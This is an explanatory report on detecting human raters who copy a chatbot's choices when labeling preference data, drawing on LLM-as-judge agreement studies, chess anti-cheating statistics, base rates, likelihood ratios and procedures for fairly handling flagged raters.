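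The null hypothesis in their test is that the model changes the group's agreement by more than a set margin. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the model fits in with the group, whereas in an ordinary test it would be evidence of a difference. The model passed for film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed for fact-checking (p = 0.155).

On the same scale as before, agreement in the fact-checking group was 0.098 with people alone and 0.100 with the model, so the failure doesn't show that the model stood out. He and colleagues attribute the result partly to small margins and high variability. However, unlike the people, the model avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the answer scale.

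The film result is also weaker than it looks. Agreement among the 19 people in the group was only 0.199, and replacing one of them with random ratings lowered it only to 0.164. The p-values tended to fall as the researchers drew more samples from the same 100 films, although resampling adds no new information. Film ratings are a matter of taste, like many preference labels, but a model can learn a film's reputation from its training data, which it can't do for two newly written chatbot replies.

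In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the model with one human rater at a time. They set aside that rater's labels and check whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that rater does, allowing the model a small disadvantage. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters.

At least one of the six models Calderon and colleagues tested, all from 2024, passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two chatbots' conversations. The small sample may partly explain that failure, since the three experts each judged about 82 pairs and a typical pair had only two judgments. They report that GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 66%.

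Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *ALTRA-TEST*, using data that included preference labels from MultiPref. Their test takes three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small allowed margin. Models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations when each used its best prompt.

On MultiPref, agreement among three people was 0.28. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of one person it rose to 0.33, and with either of two GPT-5.6 models it fell to 0.24. Three labels can be paired in three ways, and two of those pairings include the model. If x is the agreement between the model and a person, then

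agreement in the mixed group ≈ (0.28 + 2x) / 3

This gives an x of about 0.36 for Gemini and 0.22 for the GPT-5.6 models, assuming models and people use each answer about equally often. The average rater in this dataset therefore has more in common with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with another rater. A checker who uses Gemini as the reference judge can expect many raters whose answers resemble the model's.

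Models may also match some groups of people better than others. On a dataset of judgments about chatbot safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues used labels from everyone, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups when they tested each group separately. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. If honest raters from one group tend to agree with the judge more, a single cut-off will wrongly flag more raters in that group.

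Nakamura and colleagues replicated 14 studies with 13 models. The models agreed with the three researchers more than the 165 online workers did, so careful people may label more like models than like hasty people. Because everyone was applying the same written definitions, this result is more relevant to jobs with a detailed rubric than to preference labeling.

None of these studies asked whether a checker could identify a rater who had copied a model. Calderon and colleagues proved that for tasks with fixed answers, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer, though a person who always did so would stand out. Omar and colleagues devised a stricter version that also fails models for raising agreement too much, which is closer to what a checker needs, but they tested it only in simulations.

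### How chess allows for skill

Chess organizers face a similar problem. Chess programs play much better than any person, and a player can cheat by copying a program's moves. But strong players find many of the same moves on their own, so a test that flagged everyone whose moves often match a program's would mostly flag grandmasters.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess International Master, developed a well-known test that allows for this. It uses a player's rating, a number based on past results, to predict how often the player would choose the engine's move in the positions they faced. The more the player exceeds that prediction, the stronger the evidence of cheating.

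Suppose a player with a certain rating should match the engine on 55% of moves but matches it on 70% of 250 moves. The standard deviation of the match rate due to chance is about 3.1 points, so this player is 4.8 standard deviations above expectation. A player with a much higher rating might match the engine on 70% of moves in the same positions without arousing suspicion.

A chess rating is useful here because it is based on wins and losses, not on agreement with the engine. Preference labeling has no equivalent measure. A rater's agreement with other people is a poor substitute because copying a good model also raises that agreement. Even in chess, a player who cheats in every game gets a higher rating, which makes the cheating look more normal. Similarly, a rater who has used a chatbot since the first day will look more normal if the checker uses their earlier unsupervised work as the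 baseline.

### Using a rater's own labels as the baseline

The best substitute for the rating is probably labels that the rater produced under supervision. If someone agreed with the judge on 80% of pairs under supervision, 80% agreement at home isn't suspicious. The supervised and unsupervised pairs should come from the same mix of tasks.

A short supervised session isn't enough. Over 46 labels, luck makes a rater's measured rate vary by about 7 points, as much as honest raters differ from one another in the earlier example. The rater's own result and the pool's average are then equally good guides, and the best estimate lies between them:

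expected rate = w × rater's supervised rate + (1 − w) × pool average

w = s² / (s² + h(1 − h) / n)

If s is 7 points and a rater has 46 supervised labels, w is one half. If that rater scored 80% in a pool that averages 65%, their expected rate is about 73%. With 200 supervised labels, w rises to 0.81 and the expected rate to about 77%.

A baseline of 200 labels makes the test much better at catching model use by typical raters. For someone who scored 65% under supervision, a cut-off of about 76% over the next 200 labels gives a false flag rate of 1%. If that person starts copying a chatbot and reaches 85%, the test will almost certainly flag them. With the pool average alone, the cut-off was 83% and the test missed about a fifth of model users.

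The same method protects raters who share the model's tastes from false accusations, but it also makes them harder to catch if they do use a model. Someone who agreed with the model 80% of the time under supervision would be flagged only above about 87%, so a rise to 85% would usually go unnoticed. Detecting that rise with the same error rates as the earlier agreement test takes about 1,500 supervised labels and 1,500 unsupervised ones.

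Supervised labels can also show what a rater likes, which allows a test closer to Regan's. Suppose a rater picked the longer response in 90% of supervised pairs, and the checker finds 30 ordinary pairs on which the judge prefers the shorter response. Going by length alone, this rater would match the judge on about 3 of them, while someone copying a similar chatbot might match it on 25. An honest rater should actually match on more than 3, because the shorter response may be plainly better, so the checker should estimate the expected number from supervised pairs of the same kind.

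*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated only 68% of their choices, so if raters are shown their old supervised pairs again, a changed answer should not by itself be treated as suspicious. A rater's rate of agreement with the judge over many pairs should be steadier, because random changes of mind affect both periods in much the same way. Closer attention under supervision could also raise or lower that rate.

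Labels from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are another possible baseline, since few raters could have had a capable chatbot choose for them then. But few buyers will have labels that old from raters who still work for them. The replies in those pairs also came from weaker models, and the instructions and the rater's tastes may have changed since. Anthropic's HH dataset is old enough, but it doesn't record who gave each label, so it can't provide a baseline for any individual rater.

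### Whether the difference will last

The evidence that human choices remain distinct from models' is strongest on some subjective tasks. When Omar and colleagues had models rate how persuasive arguments were, none passed with the default prompt. Agreement among people was 0.31, but replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it to 0.06. By the same calculation as before, the model's agreement with a person was slightly below zero, though this may be partly because the model used the seven-point scale differently. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that models' scores followed human preferences less closely on pairs that people disagreed about.

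The gap also appears to narrow as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B passed on 2 of 17. On MultiPref, Gemini agrees with people more than they agree with one another.

Even if a future model always picked the response most people prefer, raters who copied it would agree with it more often than honest raters would on pairs where people disagree. Suppose 75% of people prefer the same response in each pair. Honest raters would agree with the model 75% of the time on average, while raters who copied it would agree nearly every time, a gap of up to 25 points. The gap would disappear on pairs where everyone agrees, and it could shrink if a chatbot learned an individual rater's tastes and chose accordingly.

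A checker's error rate depends on how large the gap between model users and honest raters is compared with the differences among honest raters. Suppose honest raters' rates of agreement with the judge have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the checker has unlimited labels and wants to catch every model user. If model users all agree with the judge 20 points more often than the average honest rater, the checker will wrongly flag about 0.2% of honest raters. That rises to about 8% with a gap of 10 points and about 24% with a gap of 5 points.

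Differences between people matter much less when the checker is assessing a whole pool. If 5% of 1,000 raters use a model, and this raises each one's agreement with the judge by 20 points, the pool's average rises by 1 point. With 200 labels per rater, chance differences between people would move that average by only about a quarter of a point. A checker with an equally precise baseline from honest raters could detect the rise, even without being able to identify many of the individual model users.

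## Combining the signals and deciding what to do about a flagged rater

In the previous section's example, a checker tests 1,000 raters on 200 pairs each and flags anyone who agrees with the reference judge on at least 80% of them. The test catches about 49 of the 50 model users. If honest raters' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, it also flags about 25 honest raters, so 66% of flags are right. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it flags about 73 honest raters, and only 40% of flags are right.

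### How many flags are right

The share of correct flags also depends on the base rate, which is the share of raters who use a model.

| Model users among 1,000 raters | Flags that are right, 7-point spread | Flags that are right, 10-point spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 11% |
| 50 | 66% | 40% |
| 200 | 90% | 76% |
| 350 | 95% | 87% |

It's hard to know which row applies. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text. In their own survey, 5.8% of the researchers who responded said they had used AI to fill in part of it. Neither figure measures how often people use AI to choose between two responses.

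A checker who hasn't measured the spread also can't tell from the number of flags whether the pool contains 50 model users or none. The test flags 74 people when there are 50 model users and a 7-point spread, but it would flag about 78 with no model users and a 10-point spread.

When Chiang and colleagues tested Chatbot Arena's check for suspicious voters, 13 of its 14 flags were right, but half of the voters in the test were anomalous. If 5% of voters were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 41% of flags would be right.

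Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, makes the same point with a medical test that is 99.9% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing 10,000 people finds that person and wrongly flags about ten others. If 1% have it, the test finds about 100 people, still with about ten false alarms. Regan puts the rate of cheating at roughly one in 10,000 for chess played in person and one in 50 online, so a player with the same test result is much more likely to have cheated if the game was online.

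### The odds for one rater

For a particular rater, the checker multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. If 5% of the pool use a model, the starting odds are 1 to 19.

A flag at 80% agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 36 if the spread among honest raters is 7 points, because the test flags 98% of model users and 2.7% of honest raters. If the spread is 10 points, the ratio is about 13. But these ratios are averages over everyone flagged, and a rater who barely reached 80% is much less suspicious than one who scored 85%. If every model user has a true rate of 85% and the spread is 7 points, a score of exactly 80% has a ratio of only about 3, which gives a 13% chance that the rater uses a model. A score of 85% has a ratio of about 85, which gives an 82% chance. The checker should therefore record each rater's score, not just whether the rater was flagged.

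Other signals can then raise or lower the odds. Suppose a rater's agreement has a ratio of 20, their response times have a ratio of 3, and their consistency on repeated pairs has a ratio of 2:

20 × 3 × 2 = 120

120 × 1/19 = 6.3, or odds of 6.3 to 1

The three signals together then give an 86% probability of model use, compared with 51% from agreement alone. In a pool where only 1% of raters use a model, the three signals give 55%.

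### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both among honest raters and among model users. If the consistency result adds no information beyond the agreement result, its ratio should be 1. The combined ratio then falls to 60, and the probability of model use falls from 86% to 76%.

This can happen because an honest rater who makes few slips will tend both to agree with a good judge and to repeat their own choices. Suppose 60% of model users and 30% of honest raters are unusually consistent, which is where the ratio of 2 came from. Among honest raters with high agreement, however, the share might also be 60%. Once the checker knows that a rater's agreement is high, consistency adds nothing. The correct calculation is

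combined ratio = ratio for agreement × (share of high-agreement model users who are consistent / share of high-agreement honest raters who are consistent)

The last share is hard to measure because honest raters with high agreement are rare. In the 7-point example, a supervised group of 100 raters would include about three of them. A practical solution is to calculate the probability with and without the doubtful signal and use the lower figure, which is 76% here.

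Easy pairs can distort all three signals, because a rater who happens to receive them will agree with the judge more, repeat more choices and finish sooner. Comparing raters on the same pairs removes this problem. Zhang and colleagues' score for what raters share beyond the model also overlaps heavily with the agreement rate, because the checker calculates both from the same choices and the same judge. Response times are more likely to add new information.

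Repeated flags can also be misleading, because an honest rater whose tastes resemble the model's will probably trigger the agreement test every month. Three flags in three months rule out bad luck, but they can all have the same innocent cause, so the checker shouldn't multiply their ratios.

Dependence matters just as much for a checker who combines z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above what one would expect from an honest rater. For three tests with an average correlation of ρ, the combined score is

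Z = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / √(3 + 6ρ)

If three tests each give a z-score of 2 and are independent, the combined score is 3.5, which an honest rater would reach in about one in 3,700 cases. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the combined score is 2.4, which an honest rater would reach in about one in 140 cases.

### Choosing a response

How much evidence a checker needs depends on what they plan to do. Let C be the harm done by taking a step against an honest rater, and B the benefit of taking it against a model user. The step is worth taking if

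probability of model use > C / (B + C)

If wrongly dismissing someone does 19 times as much harm as rightly dismissing a model user does good, the probability that the rater used a model has to exceed 95%. A paid supervised session might do only a quarter as much harm when the rater didn't use a model as it does good when they did, so 20% would be enough. The thresholds in this table are judgments of this kind, and a buyer could reasonably choose others.

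| Response | Effect on an honest rater | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels | Little, if the work is paid | A flag from any test |
| Ask for reasons | Slower work | A flag from any test |
| Hold a supervised session on fresh pairs | A few hours of paid but stressful work | About a 20% probability |
| Give the labels less weight | Their opinions count for less | Any probability, with the weight set to match |
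| Exclude the labels | Their opinions don't count | Above 50%, after allowing for overlapping signals |
| Dismiss the rater | Loss of income and reputation | Above 95%, including evidence from outside the labels |

Labels on new pairs can clear a rater who was unlucky or whose original pairs were unusual, but not one whose tastes resemble the model's. Zhang and colleagues found that some raters they treated as honest scored below the average simulated cheater, and suggest that some of these raters may have received many hard items.

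Asking raters for reasons may work better as a deterrent than as a test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that requiring written justifications can discourage careless votes. But a rater who uses a model can ask it for a justification too, and Wu's experiment showed that honest people often defend choices they never made.

Giving suspect labels less weight avoids an all-or-nothing decision. When fitting the reward model, the buyer multiplies each label's contribution by the probability that the rater did not use a model. A rater with an 82% probability of model use gets a weight of 0.18, and one with a 13% probability gets 0.87. This treats a model's labels as worthless, which may be too harsh.

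Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for graded responses when they studied pay. They compared an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Quadrupling the checks per rater cuts the buyer's loss from not seeing quality directly to about a quarter under graded pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. However, they measure quality partly by how consistently raters repeat their choices, so a buyer who paid this way could reward people who copy a consistent chatbot.

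It's possible to exclude only some of a rater's labels. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labeled posts about well-being, used software that detected when participants selected and copied text. The study excluded the labels on items where this happened and kept the participant's other labels. This was possible because the evidence was about particular items, whereas a high agreement rate doesn't show which labels came from a model.

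### A second look before an accusation

A flag based on labels shows that a rater's choices are unusual, but not why. In the 10-point example, most flagged raters are honest, so accusing all of them would produce more false accusations than true ones. Asking all of them to label more pairs would do much less harm.

Chess officials separate these two steps. Regan runs a quick screening test on every player and stresses that it is "not for judgment". If a result is high enough to cause concern, a slower test examines the positions the player faced. Most often, those positions turn out to have been more clear-cut than usual, which made the computer's moves easier to match. Regan also warns that with nearly 100,000 results a year in prize events, a few one-in-30,000 scores will occur naturally. A buyer who tests 950 honest raters every week has the same problem. If chance alone flags 0.1% of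 them each week, about 48 will be flagged at least once in a year.

Label buyers could adapt the procedure ACT uses to review suspect scores on its US college admissions test. According to ACT's *Investigating Testing Irregularities*, unusual similarity between two students' answers can start a review. The student can then send evidence, take a free private retest, or cancel the score. If the student sends evidence, a panel considers it alongside ACT's. *Handling ACT Individual Cheating Accusations* (2026), FairTest's guide for accused students, says ACT's terms allow it to cancel a score only on "substantial evidence".

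A supervised session is the equivalent of a retest for raters. Suppose a rater agreed with the judge on 85% of 200 pairs at home, which gave an 82% chance that the rater used a model under the 7-point assumptions. The table shows how a session would change that probability.

| Supervised pairs | If the rater scores 68% | If the rater scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 47% |
| 200 | above 99% | 28% |

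A short supervised session can considerably strengthen the case against a rater, but it does less to clear an honest one. At three minutes per pair, 200 pairs take ten hours, though the buyer can still use the labels. The figures assume that supervision changes only the rater's access to a chatbot. Nervousness or closer reading could also lower a rater's agreement, so the checker should measure how much other raters' scores change under supervision.

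The closest thing to a published standard for acting on such statistics comes from chess. Under the *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the international chess federation, a z-score above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online creates a presumption of cheating that the player has to rebut. FIDE set the online threshold to leave odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play after allowing for how common cheating is. A lower score of at least 2.50 can only support other evidence.

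With a 7-point spread and 200 labels, comparing a rater's agreement with the pool average can't meet the in-person standard, because a score of 5.00 would require 104% agreement. An agreement rate of 85% is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, just enough to support other evidence. But if the same rater had agreed with the judge on only 65% of 200 supervised pairs, 85% at home would be about 4.4 standard deviations above expectation, which passes the online threshold. A buyer shouldn't adopt these thresholds directly, because FIDE chose them for chess and no one has tested whether honest raters' scores follow a bell curve that far from the average.

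FIDE's procedure is easier to borrow. Unless investigators unanimously dismiss a case, they must tell the player about it in writing and allow a reply. The case stays confidential during the investigation, and people who make clearly unfounded accusations can receive a warning. Reviewers of OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, may not explain what made them suspicious, because that would help people avoid detection. A buyer could tell a rater that their labels agreed unusually often with a model's and invite a response, without revealing which model or which pairs.

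### What wrong exclusion does to the data

When an agreement test flags honest raters, it flags those whose preferences are most like the model's. Excluding them leaves a set of labels that agrees with the model less than honest raters as a whole do.

In the opening example, honest raters agree with the judge on 65% of pairs on average, and the 50 model users raise the pool's average to 66%. If the buyer excludes everyone who was flagged, nearly all the model users are gone. With a 7-point spread, the remaining honest raters average about 64.6%, so the error shrinks from 1 point too high to 0.4 points too low. With a 10-point spread, they average about 63.5%, and the new error of 1.5 points is larger than the one the model users caused. If there were only 10 model users, the buyer would replace an error of 0.2 points with one of about 1.5.

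These figures show that a cleaning step can remove almost every model user and still do more damage than they did. Average agreement isn't the only concern, though, because model users can also create a false consensus on individual pairs.

Removing flagged raters may also exclude some of the most careful ones, since careful people may label more like models than hasty people do. Nakamura and colleagues found that online workers disagreed more on texts that also divided the researchers. Losing a few careful raters is more likely to change the majority on close questions like these.

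Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after filtering. A label buyer could train one reward model on all the labels and another without the flagged raters, then see which better predicts choices made under supervision. Training a third model after removing the same number of raters at random would show how much of the difference comes from having less data.

### Published rules and documented cases

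No buyer or seller of preference labels appears to have published a rule for when label statistics alone justify action against a rater suspected of using a model. There also seems to be no documented case of a buyer excluding or dismissing a rater for model use on those statistics alone. The OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs worked under reviewers who also looked at writing style and speed.

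*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, used agreement with the majority to screen out careless workers. Workers labeled each post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. After noticing that some prolific workers seemed not to read the posts, the researchers removed the labels of anyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time and had those posts labeled again. This threshold was lenient, since a worker choosing evenly at random would agree about a third of the time. They then limited later work to people who had completed at least 20 labels and agreed with the majority at least half the time. These checks would probably not have caught a worker who copied a good model, and the second could have excluded an honest worker with unusual views.

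*3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects, and reports a much stricter test. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts because their votes differed from the consensus by an amount that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of those flags, but a strict threshold doesn't distinguish fraud from unusual taste. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, published its own test in 2024, but its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), contains no rule for removing voters.

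More is known about how researchers respond when they suspect model use in written answers, where they have text to examine. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed it, 57% excluded the answers, 27% kept them with a warning label, and 25% set them aside for separate analysis, with some doing more than one of these. About 39% rejected submissions, the same share blocked workers, and 16% withheld payment, while 30% took no action against anyone. Mercor told Cox that it removes experts from a project immediately once it has confirmed that they used AI, but it didn't explain what counts as confirmation.
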